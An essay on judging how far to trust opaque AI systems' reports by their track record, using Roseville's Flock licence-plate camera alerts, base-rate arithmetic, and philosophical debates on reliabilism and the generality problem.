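# Validating an AI system's reports about its environment by track record when its internals are opaque

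## Reports, true answers and error rates

Validation by track record is a way of deciding how far to believe an AI system's statements about its surroundings. People compare its earlier statements with what was really there, count the errors, and use the count to judge the next statement. They have long judged witnesses and thermometers in much the same way. The method matters most when nobody can tell from a system's internal workings whether a given statement is true, as is usual with the neural networks that now read licence plates and medical scans. People can use it without a theory of how the system works, but they need to take some care over what goes into the count. Licence-plate cameras in one Californian city are a good first example.

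### The Roseville alerts

Police in Roseville, California, use roadside licence-plate cameras from the company Flock Safety. According to Flock Safety's *A Guide to Benchmarking Fixed LPR Solutions*, a camera photographs each passing vehicle, software turns the picture of the plate into text, and the system produces an alert if the text matches a plate on a "hotlist" of those the police are looking for. On its website, the Roseville Police Department gives the results for 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles. The cameras had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71 percent, and the other 416 were correct matches.

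The alerts date from 2023 and 2024. Business Insider obtained the department's records and published them in July 2026. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026) quotes the main passages, including Flock's claim that its cameras read more than 96 percent of plate characters correctly in optimal conditions. Most of the misreads in Roseville were simple, such as a 2 read as a 3 or an N as a V. One driver's plate set off at least six false alerts because the software kept reading a 9 as an 8. According to TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026), a police supervisor joked about having memorised the plate.

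Flock blamed the misreads on a "particularly unique deployment": Roseville had asked for cameras that capture only the backs of vehicles, to avoid photographing faces, and the cameras were older models that sat higher and farther from the traffic than the company recommends. Flock also said that performance had since improved a good deal, but the police disputed this. No misread led to a stop or an arrest, because Roseville's officers must confirm a plate themselves before they act.

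The maker's figure of 96 percent right and the customer's finding of 71 percent wrong can both be correct, because they measure different things.

### What the system asserted, and who checked

A *report* here is a statement by an AI system about the state of its environment that is true or false, with or without a stated confidence. Before anyone can score a report, they have to decide what it asserts. Flock Safety defines an alert as a notification that a vehicle has passed a camera with a plate, or other characteristics, matching an entry in a database, but officers in a patrol car also want to know whether the car is stolen. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examined two months of alerts from cameras inside police cars, made by another company, Axon. It identified 161 alerts in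 which officers had confirmed that the plate matched but further investigation showed that the vehicle was not stolen. Those alerts were correct as statements about plates but wrong as statements about theft. One cause the review describes is that nobody had updated the list after a car was recovered.

Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, reproduces the account of a driver whose plate was 34 10 DTM and whom police picked up because the cameras were looking for 34 DTM. A Flock representative maintained that the software "correctly read what it was supposed to read". He has a point if the report meant only that the characters 34 DTM appeared on the plate, but the police took it to mean that this was the plate on the list, which was false. A supplier who can choose between these interpretations afterwards can defend nearly any result, so whoever scores the reports should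 decide beforehand what each report claims.

A *reference answer* is an answer from a source other than the system that someone uses to check a report. In Roseville a dispatcher compares the captured image with the plate on the hotlist, then asks the agency that listed the plate whether it still wants the vehicle. If officers find the car, they read the physical plate. Any of these answers may be wrong. A dispatcher can misread a blurred photograph as software can, though probably less often.

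A *track record* is the set of a system's past reports that somebody compared with reference answers, together with the results. Some impressive error rates are unreliable because nobody made that comparison. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* reports that Flock's website puts the number of alerts flagged as inaccurate at nine in a million, a figure the magazine could not verify. At that rate, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce Roseville's 1,011 misreads. More likely, busy officers who notice a bad alert mostly ignore it. An error rate based on flags counts every unflagged alert as correct, whether or not anybody found it to be right.

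Roseville's police had little besides the record to go on. They could see the photograph and the text the system produced, but not why it had read a 9 as an 8. A system is *opaque* when nobody can tell from its internal workings whether its reports are accurate. Commercial secrecy can make a system opaque, and so can the technology itself. An engineer with full access to a neural network sees a very large table of numbers and cannot tell from them how often the network will confuse two digits on a dirty plate at dusk. Outside testing would have helped. According to Business Insider, as quoted by Techdirt, the research firm IPVM tested Flock's readers in 2021 and found that they got the state wrong in about one read in ten, but IPVM said that Flock afterwards blocked it from buying cameras to test.

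### From characters to plates

The 96 percent figure is about characters. Police look for plates, and a plate is wrong if any one of its characters is wrong. Assume, for the sake of the arithmetic, that a plate has seven characters and that the software reads each correctly 96 percent of the time, independently of the others. It then reads the whole plate correctly with probability

0.96⁷ ≈ 0.75

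or three times in four. A figure that sounds close to perfect has turned into one misread plate in every four.

The assumption of independence is probably false, because mud, glare or a bad angle tends to spoil several characters together. In litigation, Flock has also given a figure for whole plates, saying that it reads 93 in every 100 correctly. The public-relations firm Red Banyan points out in *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?* that the company has never publicly reconciled this with its per-character figure. The two are compatible if the errors are concentrated on a few plates. At 96 percent per character, a seven-character plate contains 0.28 wrong characters on average. If all of those fall on 7 percent of the plates, each bad plate has about four wrong characters, as one would expect if a trailer hitch hid half the plate. But the Roseville examples, in which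 single digits were swapped for similar ones, don't fit that pattern. The two figures may come from different tests, but nobody outside the company can tell without a published method. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* found that Flock's accuracy claims have ranged from 93 to 99 percent over the years.

Even a misread rate of one in four is far below the 71 percent error rate among alerts. The rest of the gap exists because wanted cars are rare.

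### From plates to alerts

Most misreads do no harm, because the wrong characters match nothing on the hotlist and the system stays silent. Silence is in effect a report to the police that the passing car is not on the list. A road camera therefore makes a great many reports a day, nearly all of them silent and true.

Suppose that 1 vehicle in 10,000 is wanted, that the system catches 95 percent of those, and that it raises a false match for one innocent vehicle in every 4,300. All three numbers are assumptions, chosen to show the mechanism; Roseville has published nothing from which to calculate them. A million passing vehicles would then divide like this:

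| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not wanted | 233 | 999,667 | 999,900 |
| Total | 328 | 999,672 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 328 alerts, 233 (71 percent) are false, even though the system wrongly flags only one in every 4,300 innocent drivers. If the software misreads a quarter of all plates, only about one misread in a thousand has to match a listed plate to produce this many false alerts.

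(The 95 percent is generous if the cameras really do misread one plate in four, since a wanted car that passes a single camera would escape a quarter of the time. Little depends on it. With 75 percent caught, one false match per 5,400 innocent vehicles gives the same 71 percent.)

The standard terms for error rates can all be defined from this table. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which a target is present, here 100 in a million. *Sensitivity* is the share of targets that the system finds, 95 out of 100. *Specificity* is the share of non-targets that it correctly passes over, 999,667 out of 999,900, or 99.977 percent. The *predictive value* of an alert is the share of alerts that are right, 95 out of 328, or 29 percent. The predictive value of silence is over 99.999 percent. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated over cases grouped by whether a target was present. A dispatcher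 with an alert on the screen doesn't know that yet, and needs the predictive value, which is calculated over cases grouped by what the system reported.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, connects them:

predictive value of an alert = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on the base rate. On a road where 1 vehicle in 1,000 is wanted, the same camera, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would be right in about 80 percent of its alerts. Where 1 in 100,000 is wanted, it would be right in about 4 percent. Better software can make up for a low base rate, but it has to be much better. For nine in ten alerts to be right at the original base rate, false matches would have to fall from one in 4,300 innocent vehicles to about one in 95,000.

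Published alert counts offer a rough comparison for the assumed base rate of 1 in 10,000. The Oroville Police Department's *Oroville CA PD Transparency Portal* (2025) listed 546 hotlist hits against 134,843 vehicles detected in 30 days, or one for every 247 vehicles. The equivalent page for a much larger city, Oakland Police Department's *Oakland CA PD*, lists 92,964 hits against 1,450,058 vehicles, about one in 16. Both rates are far above the table's one alert per 3,000 or so vehicles. But hits include any misreads, Oakland also watches for plates on lists of its own, and one car may be counted many times. In the Los Angeles review, some 50,000 in-car alerts came from only 5,911 different plates. The true base rate in either city could be well below its hit rate, and it certainly differs from place to place, so the assumed figure is only an illustration.

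### Three meanings of "accuracy"

People use the word "accuracy" for at least three of these quantities, often without saying which: the share of all reports that are right (99.976 percent in the table), the share of alerts that are right (29 percent), and the share of real targets found (95 percent). The first can be high even if the system finds no targets. A camera that never raised an alert would score 99.99 percent, because it would be wrong only about the 100 wanted cars.

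Most press coverage of Roseville confused the accuracy of the cameras' alerts with the accuracy of their plate readings. Jalopnik reported in its headline that the cameras got plates right 29 percent of the time, but 29 percent is the share of *alerts* that were right, and alerts are a tiny and unusually error-prone selection of everything the cameras read. Red Banyan correctly makes this objection, but it doesn't follow that the cameras were performing as advertised. The arithmetic shows that a system can read 96 percent of characters correctly while 71 percent of its alerts are wrong. The count of alerts can't establish whether Roseville's cameras, with their age and awkward mounting, ever reached 96 percent.

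That count also doesn't show how many wanted cars went unnoticed. The predictive value of an alert is the only figure in the table that can be calculated from the 1,427 checked alerts, because the police checked only cases in which the system had issued an alert. Techdirt mentions at least two occasions on which criminal suspects drove through the camera network without leaving a usable photograph of a plate, but the total number of such cases is unknown. Calculating Roseville's sensitivity would require a separate list of wanted cars known to have passed the cameras, and calculating its specificity would also require a count of the innocent cars that passed them.

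### From the record to the next report

Suppose now that one more alert arrives. Nobody has checked it yet, and the question is how far to believe it. Anyone who answers from the track record is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The system's reports were accurate in the checked cases.
2. The new case is like the checked cases.
3. The system is still the same.

Therefore the new report is probably accurate.

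Philosophers have long disputed whether arguments of this form can justify belief, but everyone who trusts an instrument because it has worked before is using one. In such an argument, "accurate" has to refer to the measure that fits the decision. For a dispatcher who has just received an alert, that measure is the predictive value of alerts, which was 29 percent in Roseville's record. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that the new alert is probably false. Roseville's rule that officers must confirm every plate is a sensible response to this record, and the 416 correct matches are a reason to keep looking at the alerts.

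Flock is essentially disputing whether Roseville's conditions were like those its 96 percent covers. That figure applies to certain *operating conditions*, meaning the range of places, times, sensors, weather and subjects for which a claim of accuracy is made, and cameras that are old, high up and far from the road fall outside them. This is a fair reason not to apply Roseville's 71 percent to a city with new cameras at the recommended height, and an equally fair reason for Roseville not to have relied on the 96 percent. The base rate has to be similar too, because a city that adds thousands of plates to its hotlist can change the predictive value of its alerts even if its cameras stay the same.

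A Flock product manager told Roseville's police in one of the emails that he was "writing code as we speak" to fix the missed reads. If the new code changed how the cameras read plates, the 1,427 alerts came from software that Roseville no longer uses, and Flock's claim of improvement and the department's denial both need new cases to support them. Red Banyan's summary of the records includes one small batch from after the two-year count. In April 2025, a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week had been wrong.

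## Can past accuracy alone justify belief in a new report?

Roseville's record was a reason to distrust the next alert, but it is harder to say what a good record would justify. Suppose a plate reader had been right in 1,400 of 1,427 checked alerts, and nobody knew anything else about it, including how its makers built it, what they trained it on, or why it had worked. Would that record alone justify believing alert number 1,428? Philosophers have argued about the general question since the 1970s, and some now apply their answers to computer simulations and neural networks. They disagree mostly about what a user needs besides the record.

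### Reliability as a count and as a tendency

The theory that gives the most support to relying on track records is *process reliabilism*, from Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), it holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Eyesight and memory are reliable in this sense, unlike guesswork and wishful thinking. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, but it should be well over half and can be less than 100 percent. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable, which makes the theory attractive to anyone dealing with an opaque system.

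Reliability can mean a frequency or a propensity. The *frequency* is the share of true results among those the process has actually produced. The *propensity* is the share it would get right across a suitable range of possible cases, including ones that have never occurred. If a fair coin has landed heads ten times in a row, its frequency of heads is 100 percent, but its propensity to land heads is 50 percent. A track record gives the frequency, but someone deciding whether to believe the next report needs the propensity, because the next case isn't in the record.

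In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) borrow an illustration from Goldman. A good espresso from a reliable machine makes a good espresso tomorrow more likely, but one that a bad machine produced by luck does not. The drinker can't tell which machine she has after one cup, but after 500 she has a fair idea, at least for the beans and water she has been using. On the propensity reading, the record is evidence of reliability, and its strength depends on the number and variety of cups.

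The evidence must also be able to show that the system is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver who believes her fuel gauge without any reason to. Each time it reads "full", she takes the tank to be full and counts the reading as a success. Eventually she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Even if the gauge works, so that a reliable process produced each of her beliefs, she has learned nothing, because her list could never have contained a failure. Some philosophers would rule out all such "No Lose Investigations". Requiring reference answers to come from another source has the same effect. Flock's figure of nine flagged alerts in a million has nearly the same flaw as Roxanne's list, because it is based on complaints rather than checks.

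### Mr Truetemp

The best-known objection to reliabilism is the case of Mr Truetemp, from Keith Lehrer's *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* reprints the passage. A surgeon implants a tiny, very accurate thermometer in Truetemp's head, which causes him to have correct thoughts about the temperature. He doesn't know about the device, is only slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, and never checks an ordinary thermometer. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer concludes that he doesn't know that it is 104 degrees.

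Switching between the two readings of reliability doesn't obviously resolve the Truetemp case. Truetemp's temperature beliefs have all been true, so the frequency of true beliefs is high. The device would have been right on other days as well, so its propensity to produce true beliefs seems high too. On either reading, the belief is justified by reliabilism's standard, though many readers find it unjustified.

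Nagel (2012), in *Knowledge and Reliability*, argues that Truetemp's propensity to form true beliefs is lower than it looks. His implant is reliable, but the process that produces his beliefs also includes his unreflective acceptance of thoughts whose origin he can't explain. With almost any other implant, that habit would lead him wrong. He has had a run of true beliefs, but Nagel writes that "reliability is a modal notion, and not a diachronic one". Reliability depends on what would happen in other possible cases, so a run of true beliefs doesn't guarantee it.

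Other defenders of reliabilism doubt the intuition. Beebe (2004), in *Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties*, points out that real people who receive a new perceptual faculty adapt to it slowly and with difficulty. Beebe also reports that readers no longer find Truetemp's beliefs unjustified once they realise how much his brain must have changed. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, found that people's verdicts on Truetemp depend on which thought experiments they consider first. People who had just read a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that he knows the temperature, and an intuition that shifts so easily is weak evidence against reliabilism.

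Truetemp's case is useful to the user of an AI system because his beliefs about the temperature are accurate but have no track record. If he had compared his thoughts with a thermometer every day for a month and recorded the results, he would have a reason to believe the next one, and most of the objection would no longer apply. *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue* finds roughly the same fault, that he is neither curious nor conscientious about his strange beliefs, though the surgery is to blame for that. A police force that installs an accurate plate reader but never compares its alerts with real plates is in the same position.

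### Duede's argument from hidden limits

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, denies that checking the outputs is enough when they come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such networks, but not on "brute inductive" grounds, meaning past success alone.

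He argues that the record of deep learning in general doesn't help. Nobody has that record, because the many failed attempts to train a good network are not available to count. Even a complete record would be of little use, since we shouldn't judge one network by the successes or failures of others.

The record of one particular network is more promising. Developers test it on cases they held back from training, and Duede agrees that a network that does well on a large test has an excellent track record. His case against relying on that record alone runs roughly as follows:

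1. Test results support belief in a new report only if the new case lies within the limits in which the network works.
2. Good results don't reveal those limits. Networks with equal scores can behave differently in use (a problem called underspecification), and in many fields unusual cases are so common and so varied that a test will miss many kinds of them.
3. With a transparent model, scientists could examine the rules it follows and work out where they would fail. Opacity prevents this.
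4. Test results alone therefore don't justify belief in the new report.

Duede accepts that people relied on thermometers long before anyone understood them, and that seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know how their telescopes magnified. But he thinks a steady physical process connects such instruments to the world. Once careful tests have established a thermometer's limits, its mercury keeps expanding at the same rate. Computer simulations have a different kind of backing, because they carry out mathematical methods whose conditions of use scientists understand. He thinks a trained network has neither kind of backing, because it is a mathematical function and nobody knows what general rules it follows, if any.

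He also considers treating the network as an expert. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because of the mathematician's reputation and the journal's reviewers. But this is acceptable only because somebody can check the proof. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could inspect them.

The comparison with thermometers is weaker than it looks. By Duede's own account, early users could find an instrument's limits by careful testing, and so from a track record. A few tests could cover a wide range because mercury behaves smoothly, so a thermometer that is right at 10 degrees and at 30 will be right at 20. A network that reads worn plates correctly by day and clean plates correctly at night may still fail on a worn plate at night. It therefore needs many more tests, in more combinations of conditions, but it doesn't follow that tests can't establish its limits.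 Duede also says that no direct causal connection with the world produces a network's output. That description fits a network working on stored data better than one reading images from a camera, where light from the plate determines the image and the image determines the text.

The comparison with experts fits theorems better than it fits perception. A dispatcher who reads a 9 in a blurred photograph can't prove that it is a 9, and can give little reason beyond saying that it looks like one. Her colleagues rely on her eyesight because it has been reliable in the past. But they also have eyesight of their own and a fair idea of when it fails, which supports Duede's general point.

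His point about unusual cases also needs a qualification. He has in mind "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme values turn up so often that the variance, the usual measure of spread, is undefined. Averages of such quantities can be nearly useless. But a report is either true or false. If a true report scores 1 and a false one 0, and a share *p* of reports are true, the variance of the scores is

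*p*(1 − *p*) ≤ 0.25

however strange the cases are. A random sample of a city's alerts can therefore give a usable estimate of the share that are right, with odd plates included as often as they really occur. The sample won't show how the reader does on each kind of odd plate, and it won't help once the traffic changes. Duede's argument succeeds against anyone who takes a good record as a reason to believe any new report whatever. It does much less damage to the modest claim that the next report from the same stream, about which nothing special is known, is probably as accurate as the sampled ones.

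### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek apply Goldman's main idea to computer simulations. A researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, even if nobody has followed the computation step by step. Unlike Goldman, they require anyone who calls a method reliable to give reasons. They call the theory *computational reliabilism* and list four sources of reasons: verification and validation, robustness analysis (seeing whether differently built models agree), a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Validation includes comparing outputs with measurements. The history is mainly a history of techniques, so a design that worked in earlier programs gives some reason to trust a new program that uses it.

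Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the reasons into three types of "reliability indicator":

- *Technical performance* covers accuracy and error rates, along with the handling of data and tolerance of changed conditions.
- *Computer-based scientific practice* covers how well the system incorporates the concepts, theories and expert knowledge of its field.
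- *Social construction of reliability* covers the testing, replication and debate through which a community accepts or rejects the system's outputs.

A track record falls under technical performance, which Durán considers necessary but insufficient. Because he prefers the propensity reading, he doesn't think past successes alone can justify belief in a new report. He also points out that developers can manufacture high accuracy by selecting the data and tuning the settings. Some faults emerge only in discussion. For example, when the BenevolentAI system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, other scientists warned that it could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the debate helped establish the conditions under which the suggestion held.

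Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photos. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. The network scored 0.9540, which Durán reads as about 95 percent of faces correctly sorted. The score is an "area under the curve", the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen "criminal" photo as more criminal than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one, and it can differ from the share of right answers. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the first result was not an artifact of the method. They announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

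Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal from facial traits alone, no matter how accurate the network is. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not take into account. He compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move.

His conclusion is right, but much of it follows from a closer look at the record. The reference answer was "convicted or wanted", which is not the same as being a criminal. About 40 percent of the people in the photos had that label, far more than in any ordinary crowd. If the network had 95 percent sensitivity and specificity, and 1 person in 100 on a street had the label, only 16 percent of the people it picked out would have it. The test with random labels doesn't settle what the network had found either, because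 shuffling the labels destroys any difference between the two groups of photos, whether it lies in the faces or in the photography.

The comparison with Ptolemy even counts against the point Durán uses it to make. Medieval astronomers had good reason to use Ptolemaic tables to predict where Mars would be next month. The tables' record justified belief in the predicted position, though not in the theory behind it, and a report about a licence plate is more like the position than the theory. Another reason knowledge of the field matters is that it helps in judging whether a record will continue. No established theory connects crime with the curve of the mouth, so the network had probably found some other pattern, which might be absent from the next photo.

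Durán admits he has no rule for weighing conflicting indicators, and he leaves open how an indicator makes a system more reliable. The natural answer is that systems built or scrutinised in the way an indicator describes have been right more often. If so, the other indicators also rest largely on track records, those of methods and experts. Using them alongside a system's own record then amounts to adding evidence from similar systems, which is sensible when its own record is short or comes from narrow conditions.

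A recent application, *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026), covers people and systems working together, as Roseville's officers and cameras do. It treats past cases where the pair did better than either alone as one more indicator. The paper notes that this comparison requires the true answers, which nobody has when a decision is due, and that a pair can outperform both its members and still be bad at the task.

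### One grave error

Counting errors does not measure how serious they are. The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised this objection in a 2020 talk, which Durán discusses in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025). Suppose a face-recognition system used in criminal investigations has an almost perfect record and then identifies an innocent person as the suspect. The error rate hardly changes, but Humphreys holds that such "statistically insignificant but serious errors" are enough to withdraw the judgement that the system is reliable.

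In his reply, Durán first separates random errors from systematic ones. He proposes running the system again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is very unlikely to be due to chance. If it doesn't, the error may have been bad luck, and the user can still judge the system reliable.

The remedy for a systematic error depends on its cause. If conditions have changed, such as when people start wearing masks in front of a face-recognition system, users should suspend their trust under the new conditions but may keep it under the old ones. If users relied on a bad indicator, such as the network's use of facial traits to detect criminals, they should replace it when a better one is available. If nobody had thought of the relevant indicator, the community of experts has to find the gap. For example, NarxCare, a system that scores the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged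 a patient because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

For most neural networks, the rerun test reveals little about whether an error is systematic. A trained network normally produces the same output when given the same image, so nearly every error will look systematic. A new photograph of the same object is more informative. For example, the repeated misreading of one Roseville driver's 9 as an 8 is hard to attribute to chance.

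Suspending trust when conditions change works only if somebody notices the change in time. Durán's example of a grave error is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, and the new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had allotted. Durán describes this as a statistically insignificant failure of software that had worked until then. The failure is better described as a case unlike those already checked, because the earlier successful flights were of a different rocket.

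Humphreys is therefore right about some grave errors. One error in 10,000 reports leaves the next report about 99.99 percent likely to be true, however grave the error is. But if the error reveals a kind of case in which the system regularly fails, the user should stop believing reports about such cases and can keep believing the others. A grave error can also change what a user should do with a report that is very probably true.

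### What is at stake, and for whom

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the more harm an error would do, the larger the share of true beliefs a process must produce to count as reliable. In their example, a familiar one in philosophy, a driver with a cheque to pay in sees a long queue at the bank on Friday and remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If being wrong would mean a small fine, he can go home and say he knows the bank will be open, but if it would mean a disaster, he ought to check the opening hours first, although his evidence is the same.

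Philosophers dispute whether the stakes change what the driver knows or only what he should do. For a user deciding whether to check a report, the practical result is the same. Let *p* be the probability that the report is true, *c* the cost of checking it, and *C* the cost of acting on it if it is false. If a check always catches the error, acting without one makes sense only when

(1 − *p*) × *C* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*/*C*

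Suppose that a wrongful arrest is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary call to the dispatcher. Officers may then skip the call only if more than 99.9 percent of such reports are true. If the arrest is 100,000 times as bad, the threshold is 99.999 percent, and a system that is right 99.99 percent of the time does not meet it. This supports much of Humphreys's position without denying that the system is accurate.

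Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a system isn't reliable by itself, because a belief also depends on the person who reads the output. In their example from KIARA, a German project that develops robots for hazards such as dirty bombs, the robot's screen may label an object "door, 100%". A novice concludes that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limits is more careful. The robot's radiation mapping is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could see no radiation on the map of a contaminated laboratory and conclude that the room is safe. Some users will therefore form more false beliefs than others from a system with the same track record.

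Few users can assess all this themselves. Schmidt and Blatt would leave the assessment to certifiers, who would examine both the system and the training of its users. Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main components, the design choices and the problems the developers expect. Certification would therefore require some knowledge of the system's internals, though far less than a full explanation of each output. The certifiers also need a good track record, and Schmidt and Blatt rely on expert and public scrutiny to keep them honest.

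### What each position adds to the list of successes

None of these positions justifies believing the 1,428th alert from a list of successes alone, since even the frequency reading also requires the failures. But users and testers can meet most of the further requirements by checking more cases, or different ones, without understanding the system's internals. The right-hand column gives an example of each requirement for a city with plate readers.

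| Position | What it requires besides past successes | Example for a plate reader |
|---|---|---|
| Reliabilism, frequency reading | The failures too, and the same process behind the new report | Police check every alert in a period and start a new count when the software changes |
| Reliabilism, propensity reading | Evidence that the successes would continue in other cases that could occur | The checked alerts include nights, rain and dirty plates |
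| Lehrer | A reason, available to the user, to think the source accurate | Officers know who checked the alerts and what they found |
| Duede | Knowledge of the limits within which the network works | Testers vary angle, dirt and light until the reader fails |
| Durán | Sound methods, knowledge of the field and outside scrutiny | The maker publishes its test method and sells cameras to independent testers |
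| Humphreys | An account of how serious the errors are | The city lists separately any misreads that led to a stop |
| Schmidt and Blatt | A threshold that fits the harm, and an assessment that includes the users | The city scores officers' decisions as well as the alerts |

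## Choosing the conditions a test covers and the cases in it

A track record supports belief in a new report only if the new case is like the checked ones, and any new case will be like them in some ways and unlike them in others. Suppose a license plate reader gets 96 percent of all plates right, 90 percent at night, and 70 percent at night from a camera on a bridge, where a street lamp shines into the lens. A new night photograph from the bridge belongs to all three groups. All three figures are correct, but an officer looking at the photograph needs to know which one to use.

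### One report, many classes

Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) raises it against process reliabilism, Goldman's theory of justified belief. In its example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. What happened in her eyes and brain happened once, and only a type of event can have a success rate. This event belongs to many types. Smith was using her eyesight, judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last of these would usually fail, but here the obstruction was a window pane.

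Conee and Feldman think the prospects for any solution are "worse than bleak". They require a solution to follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts, and reach those verdicts through reliability rather than some other standard, such as whether the believer had good evidence. Without a general principle, anyone could pick a type for each case that gives the verdict they want. Everyday categories fail because they are too broad. For example, a hasty glance is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has.

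Making the classes narrower doesn't solve the problem either. If the officer keeps adding details about the photograph, she ends up with a class that contains only this photograph. The reader's accuracy over that class is either 100 percent or zero, and she can't find out which without already knowing the plate number.

A tester can use any class that meets two requirements, even if it isn't the uniquely correct one that philosophers want. The user must be able to tell that a new case belongs to the class before anyone knows the right answer, and somebody must have checked enough cases of that kind. "Photographs that the software misreads" fails the first requirement, and "foggy nights on the bridge" may fail the second. Among the classes that meet both, the narrowest is usually the best guide. An officer who knows that the photograph came from the bridge should use the 70 percent figure.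 A clerk who sees only the text of the plate doesn't know that, so he is right to use the 96 percent figure.

### Similar images and similar answers

One proposal for AI systems narrows the class of relevant cases in two steps. The first step selects cases by the system's answer. If the system labels an image a hammer, the relevant cases are the images it labels as hammers and the images that really show hammers, including any it missed. The second step keeps only images that differ from the present one in modest and plausible ways, such as the angle or the light. The proposal also requires that the system's accuracy over this range not be accidental, for instance because its makers trained it on similar images.

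The proposal is meant for systems that are accurate in ordinary use but inaccurate over the full range of inputs they could be given. Most image-recognition networks are like this. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested a network on pictures of vehicles. It recognised them perfectly in their usual positions but got 97 percent of other possible poses wrong, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough and an overturned fire engine for a bobsleigh. An average over all poses would make the network look worthless, although nearly every bus on the road is upright. Under the proposal, a user can believe the network about an upright bus but should ignore it about an overturned one, which seems right.

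Faces are a harder test of the proposal because all of them are ordinary. In a 2018 paper, Buolamwini and Gebru examined commercial programs that classify people as men or women from photographs. Accuracy was about 99 percent for white men but 65.3 percent for the group with the lowest accuracy, where guessing would give about 50 percent. An overall figure would lie between the two and be wrong for nearly everybody. The proposal again gives sensible results because it judges each report by the program's accuracy on similar faces.

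It is less clear what makes two images similar. A pixel-by-pixel comparison treats a plate ending in 8 and the same plate ending in 9 as nearly identical, and the same plate by day and by night as very different. Yet a small change can alter a network's answer, and researchers have made a network mistake a yellow bus for an ostrich by changing the picture slightly. A fully satisfactory measure of similarity would have to follow whatever the network responds to, but nobody can see that in an opaque system, so testers use conditions that people can observe, such as the light, the camera and the kind of subject. They can then check whether accuracy is roughly steady within each condition, and divide that condition further if it isn't.

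Nobody should choose the range of conditions a test covers by looking at where the system did well. Adding two numbers is a bad way to multiply them, but it gives the right answer for 2 × 2, so it would have a perfect record on a test that contained only that problem.

### Body-camera footage

The answer a system gives can matter as much as the conditions under which it answers. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models understand video from police body cameras. The team collected recordings that were already public, then labelled what the officers and civilians were doing second by second. The footage totals 185 hours and comes from Illinois, California, Texas and the District of Columbia, according to Princeton Engineering's account of the study, *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (September 2026). Thirty-three students watched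 clips of one second, ten seconds and one minute and noted whether an officer ran, handcuffed someone, drew a weapon or gave medical help. On the one-minute clips, the most accurate of the 12 models were right about 77 percent of the time and the least accurate 11 percent.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a report of a drawn gun from one of the best models is 77 percent likely to be true. Gonzalez Saez-Diez and colleagues found that even the best models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, struggled with high-risk actions like "Weapon Out". An overall score can easily hide this. Imagine a model that is right on 90 percent of the easy questions, which make up four-fifths of a test, and on 25 percent of the hard ones. Its score is

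0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77

A department that wants to find every drawn gun needs the model's sensitivity and predictive value for that action alone.

The form of the question matters too. Part of the test was multiple choice, which gave the model a short list that included the right answer. A department asking what happened on a recording has no such list to provide. Tests that ask other questions about police video have also produced different figures. University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* describes models that separated minor encounters in New York from "Level 3" stops, for which the law requires reasonable suspicion. Their accuracy ranged from about 72 to 91 percent. It is unclear whether they are better than the models in the Princeton study, because the models, the recordings and the question were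 all different.

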